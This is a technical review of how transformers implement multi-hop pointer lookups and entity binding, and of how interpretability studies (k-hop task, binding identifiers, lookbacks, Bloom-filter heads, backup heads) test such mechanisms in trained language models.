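Sanford and colleagues designed the k-hop task, which is simple enough to investigate all four claims. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the position just after it. The task is to make k hops in a row and output the token where the last hop lands.

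In the text "baebcabebdea", with positions numbered from 1, the final token is "a". The previous "a" is at position 6 and is followed by "b" at position 7, so one hop gives "b". The last "b" before position 7 is at position 4 and is followed by "c", so two hops give "c". There is no earlier "c", so a third hop fails and the correct output is a blank.

In symbols, find¹(i) is the largest j ≤ i for which the token at position j − 1 equals the token at position i, or 0 if no such j exists. Further hops repeat the step, so findᵏ(i) = find¹(findᵏ⁻¹(i)). The model must give the answer at every position, using only the text up to that point.

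Researchers have found induction heads, which are circuits that make one hop, in many language models. Longer chains seem to need one layer per hop, since each hop starts where the last one ended.

### Doubling the pointers

Sanford and colleagues' construction needs far fewer layers. It uses a masked transformer with one head per layer and a width that does not grow with k or the length of the text.

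In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. In the second, every position finds the most recent position whose preceding token equals its own token. It stores that position's number as a pointer, which covers one hop. In each later layer, every position follows its pointer and copies the pointer it finds there, which doubles the number of hops its pointer covers.

In the example text, a chain of four hops leads from position 11 to position 9, then 8, 4 and 2. The table shows the pointers stored along the way.

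| Position | Token | After layer 2 (one hop) | After layer 3 (two hops) | After layer 4 (four hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | e | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | b | 8 | 4 | none |
| 8 | e | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | b | 2 | none | none |
| 2 | a | none | none | none |

In layer 3, position 11 attends to position 9 and copies its pointer, 8. In layer 4, position 11 attends to position 8, whose pointer is now 2. Position 2 holds "a", so four layers are enough for four hops.

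The theorem gives the number of layers as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is correct for powers of two, so 16 hops take six layers. For other values of k, the doubling method needs one more layer than the theorem gives. For example, with three hops, the longest pointer after layer 3 covers two hops, so a position can only follow it and copy a one-hop pointer from there in layer 4. The published proof combines the pointers one layer too early, so for k = 3 it reaches only two hops. Rounding up instead of down fixes the formula, and L layers can then handle up to 2^(L−2) hops.

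Each lookup in this construction uses the kind of numerical address described earlier to fetch data from one position, so the data arrives unmixed and needs no decoding. If a trained model solves the task this way, that is evidence that training can produce addresses and pointers, but not that it produces redundant packets.

### What does not fit

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention layer with k heads and no feed-forward network cannot solve the task for k + 1 hops. The proof rewrites parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, as a hop task.

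The parity problem for two bits can be encoded as the text "a, x, b, 1 − x, ?, y, ?", where x is the first bit and y is "a" if the second bit is 0 and "b" if it is 1. From the final question mark, the first hop leads to y. The second hop leads to whatever follows the earlier copy of that letter, which is x if the second bit is 0 and 1 − x if it is 1, and this value is the parity of the two bits. A layer that could make two hops could therefore compute the parity of two bits, which a single head of this kind cannot do.

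For deeper models, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture implies that depth must grow at least as log k if the model is narrow compared with k, in which case the doubling method is close to optimal. Transformers with the nearest-neighbour attention of Liu and colleagues can also solve the task with a number of layers proportional to log k.

Recurrent networks seem to do much worse. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a width at least proportional to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. This bound is only informative for very long texts. For k = 4, k⁶ is 4,096, so the bound doesn't constrain the width at the text length of 100 used in their experiments.

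### The depth threshold in trained models

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers, four heads per layer and a width of 128. Each text had 100 tokens. The first token represented k, which they drew at random from 0 to 16, and the rest came from an alphabet of four symbols, with no symbol appearing twice in a row. They trained each model on 3.2 million texts without reusing any.

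The table compares the largest k that each model handled well with the limits from the theorem and from the doubling method.

| Layers | Largest k learned well | Limit from the printed formula | Limit of the doubling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 (the largest tested) | 31 | 16 |

Sanford and colleagues' results match the corrected limit better than the printed formula, although they describe the results as matching the printed formula. For instance, the three-layer model's error was at most 1% for one and two hops but rose rapidly from three hops on.

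This is fairly strong evidence that training can find solutions as shallow as the constructed one, but weaker evidence that training finds that same solution, because any method that joins two equally long chains in every layer would have the same threshold.

The threshold is also less sharp than it looks in the table. The four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong at 16 hops, which is still better than the 75% expected from random guessing among four symbols. Sanford and colleagues suspect that the models partly exploit the small scale of the experiment. The width of 128 exceeds the number of tokens, and each hop goes back only about three positions on average, so a model might work out short chains from the nearby text without using pointers.

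Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, although a wide three-layer model has about three times as many parameters as a narrow four-layer one. The construction would not benefit from the extra width, so it does not explain this gain.

### Comparing attention patterns

To look inside the models, Sanford and colleagues compared each head's attention weights with the pointers in the construction. They put the weights into a matrix A and built a second matrix B, which has a 1 wherever a position's pointer for a given number of hops leads and a 0 everywhere else. Their measure of similarity is

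‖A ⊙ B‖² / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A head that always puts all its weight on the right position scores 1. One that splits its weight equally between the right position and a wrong one scores only 0.35, so the measure favours decisive heads.

The next table shows where one head in each layer of the six-layer model read from on a text with k = 16.

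| Layer | Construction reads from | Trained head reads from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the previous position | the previous position |
| 2 | one hop away | one hop away |
| 3 | one hop away | one hop away |
| 4 | two hops away | two hops away |
| 5 | four hops away | three hops away |
| 6 | eight hops away | eight hops away |

The resemblance is striking for a model that started from random weights, but there is a mismatch in layer 5. In the doubling scheme, no pointer covers more than four hops after layer 4, so a head reading from three hops away could produce a pointer of at most seven hops. The eight-hop reading in layer 6 must therefore depend on something else, perhaps one of the other three heads in layer 5.

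Averages over ten texts showed a similar pattern. In the four-layer model, which succeeded at k = 4, heads in layers 2 and 3 followed one-hop pointers and the last layer used two-hop pointers, exactly as in the construction. The same model failed at 16 hops. In that case, a head in layer 2 still followed one-hop pointers, but the deeper heads did not match any pointer well.

Some of the trained heads are more flexible than those in the construction, which is built for a single value of k. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model followed pointers of one, three, five or seven hops, depending on the k it was given.

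All this evidence concerns where the heads read, not what they copy. A head that attends to position 8 might copy the pointer stored there, the token, or something irrelevant, and later layers might not use whatever it copies. Sanford and colleagues report no interventions that would settle this, and they call their single-text comparison "not conclusive".

In the constructed example with k = 4, position 8 holds a pointer to position 2 after layer 3. Suppose a researcher replaces this pointer with one to position 5, which holds "c". If the model works by doubling pointers, its answer at position 11 should change from "a" to "c". A change to some other letter would show that the stored information matters, but not that it is a pointer.

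### Why easy examples matter

Later experiments were less successful. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on the task for one, two and three hops. They counted a task as solved if at least one of five training runs reached 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. The models solved one hop even at length 256, the longest tested. They solved two hops only at length 8 and never solved three hops, although four layers are enough for four hops by doubling.

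It is hard to be sure why the two studies got different results, because they differ in many ways. Altabaa and colleagues used at most 65,536 training examples per model, but a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation, because Sanford and colleagues' models came close to their best performance when trained on only 3,000 texts, each with a correct answer to learn from at every position. A more likely reason is that Sanford and colleagues mixed easy and hard cases in their training data, while Altabaa and colleagues treated each number of hops as a separate task.

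*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this matters. The task it studies combines facts in the text with facts the model must learn in training. For example, the model might read that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and then be asked what day John plays. To answer, it needs to have learned that a quarterback plays football.

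The formal version replaces each fact with a reordering of N items. The model applies k learned reorderings and k given ones in alternation. If k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this by doubling.

Suppose a model has learned every reordering except one, which it guesses at random. That step sends each item to a random place, and the later steps cannot correct the error. The model's final answer is then correct only about once in N times, no better than if it had learned none of them. Training on the hardest cases alone therefore gives hardly any reward for partial progress.

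Wang and colleagues prove a formal version of this for learners that use their data only through averages of limited accuracy, a common stand-in for gradient descent. If all the examples have the full k steps, either the number of examples or the running time must grow exponentially with k, even though roughly Nk examples contain enough information in principle.

Adding easier examples to the training data removes the obstacle. If the data also include chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the number of examples needed grows only as a fixed power of k and N. The first layer learns single steps, the second learns to join two of them, and so on. The layers learn one after another even when all the lengths are mixed together instead of presented in order of difficulty, because a layer gets no useful signal until the layer below it works.

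This proof is limited because Wang and colleagues fixed the value matrices in advance to match the construction and trained only the queries, keys and output layer. It shows that training finds where to read when what to copy is already set. In a separate experiment, they trained all the parts of a standard transformer. It learned four-step chains from 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four steps, but failed to learn them when all the examples had four steps.

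*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* leaves a similar gap. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) construct a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search, writing down one step at a time. This search follows one path through a graph until it gets stuck, then backs up to try another. Deeper versions can also look ahead by doubling, so a model with L layers, where L is at least 3, can check what lies within 1 + 2^(L−3) steps. That is two steps for three layers and nine for six. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient descent can learn the search, given carefully chosen training data, but only in the two-layer version. For deeper models, they show that the look-ahead can be built, but not that training finds it.

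Training can fail even on tasks that a model could easily represent. Altabaa and colleagues report that their four-layer models could not learn the parity of eight bits, although there are only 256 strings of that length. Accuracy on the training data itself was between 50% and 59%. The models also could not learn to tell whether a list of edges contains a given edge until the researchers gave them feedback on every edge in the list instead of only the final answer. For tasks like these, a construction is a poor guide to what training will achieve. Altabaa and colleagues found that across seven theories of transformers, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, because predictions of ease often rest on hand-built solutions.

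### When training finds a different algorithm

Even if training can reach the constructed solution, it may settle on another, since the same task often has several. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three competing circuits for the one-hop task in a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. The researchers trained this model from 12 random starting points and tracked the strength of seven components during each run. The components that grew together showed which circuit the model had learned. Showing that training prefers one solution requires repeated runs like these, because a single run cannot show whether a different starting point would have led to another solution.

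In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that their models chained stored facts using an algorithm that involves no doubling. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations, with questions that chained two, three or four facts. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps.

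The models succeeded, but only with a lot of training. About 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy on new two-hop questions. The models needed ten times as many questions to learn three hops and a hundred times as many to learn four. Presenting easier questions first considerably reduced the number needed. Simply mixing easy and hard questions helped only a little, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' theorem.

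To find out how the four-hop model worked, Yao and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate people from the residual stream. The first intermediate person became readable in the early layers and the later ones in deeper layers. They then ran the model on two questions, replaced the residual stream at one layer and position in one run with that from the other, and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. They conclude that the model looks up one fact after another across its layers. The required depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of hops, not its logarithm.

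The difference between the tasks probably explains why. In the k-hop task, every intermediate token has its own position in the text, so all positions can prepare their pointers at the same time. The question about Jennifer does not mention Robert, so no position can look up Robert's teacher until the model has identified Robert. The model could in theory combine "teacher of" and "instructor of" before looking at Jennifer, but it would then have to hold the answer for all 500 people at once. A construction for one task can therefore be misleading when applied to a task that looks almost the same.

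### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers have many tools for finding out which parts of a trained model do what, but these tools are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Constructions have a second use here, regardless of what training does, because researchers can test the tools on a hand-constructed model whose right answer is known from the start.

Compilers can produce such models in large numbers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents one that takes a program in a small language called RASP and outputs the weights of a transformer that runs it. Operations that combine information from several positions become attention heads, and operations on a single position become feed-forward layers. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream.

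For example, a program might compute the share of tokens up to each position that are "x". For the text "xacx", the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. A tool for finding circuits should identify exactly those two components, and any extra or missing component is an error in the tool.

The choice of language limits what such tests cover. C-RASP, a related language that Altabaa and colleagues examine, can move information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions have some property. Counting is enough to check whether brackets balance. One head computes the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and the text is balanced if the closing share never exceeds the opening share and the two are equal at the end.

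But counting is a very inefficient way to look something up. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a certain family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m, the length of any C-RASP program must grow at least as fast as 2ᵐ/m. A single softmax head can do these tasks with a width proportional to m, because it can match queries to keys. Testing a tool only on compiled C-RASP programs would therefore leave out heads that choose their source by content, and such heads carry out most of the constructions in earlier sections.

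Altabaa and colleagues trained models on bracket texts of up to 32 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five runs each. Only one run succeeded at every length, and its model had no position encodings, as the hand-constructed bracket-counting program requires. It is plausible that this model learned to count, but its accuracy on long texts does not prove it.

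Rules of language can be written into weights in the same way. Suppose one coordinate p is 1 for positive words such as "good", and a head that reads the previous position sets a second coordinate g to 1 if the word there is "not". A feed-forward layer can then compute

positive = ReLU(p − g) and negative = ReLU(p + g − 1).

"Good" alone scores +1, and "not good" scores −1. "Not very good" gets a positive score because the rule checks only the word before "good". The designer can add another rule to fix this, but each fix brings new exceptions.

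Hand-coded transformers of this type have translated sentences and judged grammar only on toy collections of at most a few hundred sentences. They also need testing on sentences the designer has not seen, because a designer who keeps adding rules to fix particular mistakes can overfit, just as training can. Even small ones have an advantage over letter-counting programs as test cases for interpretability tools, because their coordinates stand for things like negation, which researchers also look for in real language models.

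### Are hand-built models too clean?

The main objection to such tests is that hand-built models are much tidier than trained ones. In a compiled model, each variable has its own coordinates, each head has one job and unused weights are exactly zero. Trained models store features in superposition, spread one job over several heads and use one head for several jobs, like the last-layer head in the k-hop model that followed pointers of different lengths. A tool could do well on hand-built models just because they lack these complications.

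The objection is sound, but it applies mainly when a tool succeeds on a compiled model. A tool that cannot find a two-component circuit with no interference is unlikely to do better on a real language model. Compiled models are therefore more useful for ruling tools out than for showing that they work.

Researchers have tried to make compiled models messier while still knowing the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress them into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share dimensions. This can change the computation. For a program that sorts tokens, the compressed model gave nearly the same outputs as the compiled one but had different intermediate values. The 557 small circuits packed into a network of 1,000 neurons, described earlier, are a similar test case, because their designer knows both the mechanism and the expected interference.

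For the 2024 benchmark *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained models to implement known programs instead of compiling the programs into weights. During training, they replaced an internal value with the one computed from a different input, and penalised the model if its output did not change as the program's would. They also penalised it if components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The resulting models have the same circuits as the compiled programs but more realistic weights, and the benchmark uses them to compare methods for finding circuits automatically.

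A different compromise is to train a model normally but make it wide enough that it does not need superposition. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* does this for the two-hop task with a five-layer transformer. Its width of 1,024 dimensions is just enough to give every direction in the analysis its own part of the residual stream. The training included one-hop answers as well as two-hop ones, another case of mixing easy examples with hard ones.

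Each of these methods adds realism but has a drawback. Researchers who train with penalties know the mechanism because they impose it, so the resulting models don't show which mechanism ordinary training would produce. The roomy two-hop model is trained without an imposed mechanism, so researchers then have to work out which one it learned.

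## Evidence of addresses, hashes and redundancy in language models

The k-hop models learned from data made for a single task, but language models learn from ordinary text. A language model therefore acquires a mechanism for addressing or redundancy only if the mechanism helps it predict the next word or arises as a side effect. Researchers have found mechanisms that closely resemble numerical addresses in several language models, but the evidence for hashes and error correction is much weaker.

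### Binding identifiers

Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model must connect him with Thailand. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models do this by attaching the same label, a binding identifier, to both members of a pair. The vectors for Alice and France contain identifier 0, and those for Bob and Thailand contain identifier 1. When asked about Bob, the model can then find the country with the matching identifier.

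Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the identifier is a vector, which the model adds to the word's vector. If so, averaging over many texts should cancel out the words and leave the difference between two identifiers. They estimated this difference from 500 samples in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They then used it to swap identifiers without changing the words, and measured how often the model still answered according to the original text.

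| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The most informative row is the last, where two swaps that each ruined the answers on their own cancelled out when combined. This should happen if the model only checks whether the identifiers match. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

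The identifiers do not depend on where the vectors are. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the two people's vectors swapped places, the answers hardly changed. An identifier may still record which pair came first, but by then the model has written that information into the vector.

Unlike one-hot addresses, binding identifiers form a continuous space. Many weighted combinations of two identifiers also work as identifiers, but when identifiers are too close together, the model confuses the pairs they belong to and its accuracy falls to about 50%. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads may compare identifiers by their inner products, which would explain this confusion.

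The identifiers also seem fairly general. With three pairs, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about countries, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing. The interventions worked more reliably in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the models used a different mechanism.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

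A binding identifier shows what the model matches, but not how the answer reaches the end of the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this route in Llama-3-70B, using short stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

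In their account, the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second. At the position of each drink, it stores the labels of the character and object alongside the drink's label. The model then answers with two lookups. It uses the labels for Carla and the cup to retrieve the label "second drink", then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback. The final position holds a pointer, which supplies the query. The earlier position holds a matching address, which supplies the key, and a payload, which the head copies. The model therefore performs the index lookup of the hand-constructed transformers twice.

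To test the account, they ran the model on a second story with new drinks, in which the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the final position from this run into the run on the original story, where the answer was "coffee". The answer should change to "tea" if the vector already contained the word, or to "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it contained only a pointer to the first drink.

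Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The second lookup therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. The answer "beer" is strong evidence for a pointer because it is wrong for both stories.

Another experiment separated an address from its pointer. It used stories with a sentence stating whether one character can see what the other does. Changing that sentence's vectors altered the answer only up to layer 23, while changing the question's vectors altered it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both sets of vectors did. This fits a lookup in which the pointer and the address must change together to keep matching.

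Prakash and colleagues report similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. All the stories had two characters, and the main experiments used only stories the model answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds on simple cases.

A lookback, like a packet, keeps a payload next to its address. The head uses the address only to choose where to read, so it can copy the payload without the address. The packet scheme must send the address with the payload because the receiver gets a mixture of payloads and has to separate them.

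### Matching queries to keys

Prakash and colleagues intervened on the residual stream, but intervening there does not show whether a head's queries and keys carry the identifiers. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested this directly in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Their prompts place a rabbit in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T, then swap the contents of R and S and end with a question about what R contains.

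When the question arrives, the models replace box R's identifier with box S's and retrieve the object that originally went with box S. They do not seem to rewrite the list after the swap. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

Oh and Demberg then looked at the heads that determine where the model attends. They averaged the queries and keys for each identifier over 100 prompts and used the differences between these averages to change one identifier into another. Changing the query should redirect attention to the items with the new identifier, and so should swapping the identifiers in the keys. Changing both the query and the original items' keys should leave attention on those items, because they match again.

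The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new items and attention to the original ones.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B behaves much like a constructed lookup. Changing its query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, and changing the keys as well cancelled the effect. However, the new identifier received the most attention in only 47% of cases. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern, but so weakly that it is hard to distinguish from the effect of a random change.

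In the Llama models, the query change had little effect, and the two changes did not cancel each other out. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. The models evidently find the right objects, but the estimated queries do not show how the models specify which object to find.

### Several addresses for one item

An address based on order works well for two or three pairs but poorly for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an item.

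Suppose a text contains the sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea", followed by the question "What does Tim love?" The positional mechanism retrieves the answer from the fourth group. The lexical mechanism retrieves it from the group that contains "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has found.

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on another text, in which Ann was in the second group and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the final position of this run into the run on the original text. The positional mechanism should give "jam", the lexical one "ale" and the reflexive one "pie".

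With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. When none of the mechanisms predicted the answer, it usually came from a group near the one the positional mechanism indicated. Constructed addresses would produce similar errors if their score gaps were too small. Unlike the layer-norm hash, which gets steadily less precise as the numbers grow, the positional mechanism becomes precise again near the end of the list.

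The reflexive mechanism is useful, though it seems roundabout, because the mask hides later positions from earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", so a model answering "Who loves tea?" cannot search for a name labelled "tea". It can instead use the position of "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim", then follow that pointer.

To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers copied one that pointed to "cod", a word missing from the original text. The model did not answer "cod" unless they copied the vector one layer later, when it contained the word itself.

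Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the predictions of Gemma-2-2B. It adds a broad peak around the positional mechanism's group to sharp peaks at the groups that the other two mechanisms indicate. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. A formula that put all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

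Having three ways to find an item could protect a model against a damaged query, which the packet scheme handles badly. It would not help if the stored item were damaged, because all three lead to the same item. There is also no evidence that training combines them for protection, since each works in cases where another is weak.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) offers further evidence against dedicated storage. In Qwen and Pythia models, it found that an object's colour was only slightly easier to read at the object's own position than at another object's, and that this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The models could still use the link between object and colour, apparently by rereading it from its source when a question required it.

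The number of pairs that models can keep apart is also modest. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026, *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*) increased the number of pairs until recall fell to halfway between a model's single-pair accuracy and chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 24 pairs, and 24 was the most the test could register.

In the Pythia family, the limit stayed between 3 and 6 pairs while the parameter count grew 29-fold. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 24 pairs. Even a head with 64 dimensions can hold 64 exactly orthogonal addresses, so the low limits probably reflect what the models learned rather than a shortage of dimensions.

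### Bloom-filter heads

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) makes the most explicit claim that language models contain a hashing structure. It identifies attention heads that detect whether the current token has appeared before and compares them to Bloom filters, the membership tests described earlier.

Balogh used 100 groups of sentences. In each group, one sentence repeated a word, such as "doctor", another replaced the repetition with a synonym, such as "physician", and a third had no repeated word. In GPT-2 small, four of the 144 heads attended 51 to 146 times as strongly to a word's earlier occurrence as to an unrelated word. He found similar heads in two larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia-160M.

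A Bloom filter produces more false positives as it fills up. To test whether attention heads do the same, Balogh kept the input at 200 tokens and varied how many different tokens came before a new one. He counted a false positive when a head's attention to earlier tokens exceeded 0.1 even though the new token had not appeared before. In the table, "1.11" means head 11 in layer 1, and layers and heads are numbered from 0.

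| Different earlier tokens | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Head 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Head 1.11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Head 3.0 and ordinary heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh reports that head 1.11 fits the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 1.0, a capacity of about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions. This is much weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because three of the five points are at 100%, which leaves only two informative points to fit two adjustable numbers. A real Bloom filter also cannot have 0.86 hash functions.

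A good fit to the formula can be misleading. Head 3.0 fitted it with an R² of 0.99 in an earlier version of the experiment, which also varied the length of the text. When Balogh held the length constant, the head's false-positive rate was 100% throughout, and he concluded that it attends to everything before the current token.

The ordinary heads also score 100%, so a high rate may only mean that a head attends broadly when it finds no match, and does not indicate a full filter. More distinct tokens in the earlier text also give a head more places to attend, which could push head 1.11 over the threshold without any hashing.

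Heads 0.1 and 0.5 are much better detectors, but they do not follow the Bloom filter formula. Balogh calculates that a 64-bit Bloom filter holding 180 items would give false positives more than 94% of the time, compared with at most 4% for these heads.

A simpler explanation is that these heads compare the current token with each earlier one. A Bloom filter merges all its items into one array of bits, whereas an attention head has a separate key for every earlier token. If the tokens' keys are nearly orthogonal, 64 dimensions can distinguish far more than 64 tokens. Balogh also ran an existing test for duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. Heads 0.5, 0.1 and 1.11 ranked first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small.

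Their errors also fit this explanation. When the new token's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an earlier token's, head 0.5 gave false positives 37% of the time and head 1.11 gave them 85% of the time. At a similarity of 0.4, the rates were 0% and 1%. Balogh interprets this as locality-sensitive hashing, but any head that compares tokens by inner products would tend to confuse similar ones.

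Replacing the outputs of the four heads with their averages also damaged predictions slightly more on sentences without repeated words than on sentences with them, so the heads do more than detect repetition. Balogh acknowledges that his evidence is behavioural and that he did not analyse the weights.

### Hashing in factual recall

A different hashing hypothesis concerns facts a model learns in training. The name "Michael Jordan" takes two tokens, both of which also occur in other names, so a model must respond to the combination to recall that he played basketball.

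In the 2023 *Fact Finding* posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sports athletes play. One hypothesis was that early feed-forward layers turn each name into a code that looks unrelated to the codes of similar names. Later layers could then look up the sport without confusing Michael Jordan with other people called Michael or Jordan. Such a code would be a hash in the usual sense, unlike the layer-norm hash.

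The hypothesis did not hold up in its pure form, because the supposed hashing layers already partly looked up known athletes instead of treating all names alike. The researchers did not rule out a mixture of hashing and lookup, but they could not explain how individual neurons stored the facts.

### Messages spread over several heads

The packet scheme writes several copies of a message into one head's value vector. A trained model could also spread a message over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in an 18-layer transformer at Anthropic. *Progress on Attention* (2025) presents their findings as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

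In one experiment, researchers trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature detects one type of information at the sending position, moves it using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns, and writes it at the receiving position. The researchers compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected apparently unrelated tokens.

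Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of spreading across layers. When they compressed the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together instead of separately, they needed only about half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that the two layers carry related information.

These results support superposition but not error correction. Several heads may each contribute part of a message, in which case losing one head would damage it. Even full copies would be hard to use as backups, because heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. If three heads added the same vector to the same coordinates, the receiver would get three times that vector. Losing one head would weaken the signal, and the receiver could not read the copies separately. The packet scheme keeps the copies separate by putting each in its own slot.

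Jermyn and colleagues also found that the information a feature moves seems closely tied to where the feature moves it. A designer can choose queries and keys separately from values, but the two may become linked during training, which makes trained heads harder to analyse.

Their features inherit the original attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attends to a particular place. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that Kamath and colleagues (2025) later addressed this question by tracing how query-side and key-side features jointly determine attention patterns. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also analyses this interaction. Such methods are better suited to finding addresses than redundant copies, which would be in the values.

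### Backup heads and self-repair

Trained models often keep working after researchers remove a component that seemed essential. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, for example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, did most of the name copying. Yet removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

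One possible cause of this redundancy is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero and so favors models that have backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers also compensated for a missing attention layer in a model trained without dropout.

Some of this self-repair does not involve copies. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when the word appears in the text and earlier layers already predict it. In *Copy Suppression*, they estimate that this suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task with names.

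Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and a later head subtracts 1 because the score is high, leaving a total of 2. Without the first head, the later one subtracts nothing and the total is 0. The first head contributed 3, but removing it lowers the total by only 2. The model seems to have compensated for a third of the head's effect, although it had no second copy of the message.

Layer normalisation can have a similar effect. Suppose a vector is (3, 4), with length 5. Dividing by the length makes the second entry 0.8. If a researcher removes the first entry, the length falls to 4 and the second entry becomes 1, so what remains in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this rescaling can restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found that self-repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overcorrected,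 and varied widely between texts.

In the packet scheme, by contrast, every copy is present before anything goes wrong, and the decoder has a rule for choosing an intact one. Backup heads may provide redundancy in particular tasks, but nobody has shown that a model checks several copies of a message and discards the damaged ones. Backups also make circuits harder to find, because they can hide a head's importance when only that head is removed. Oh and Demberg warn that their circuits may omit redundant or backup components.

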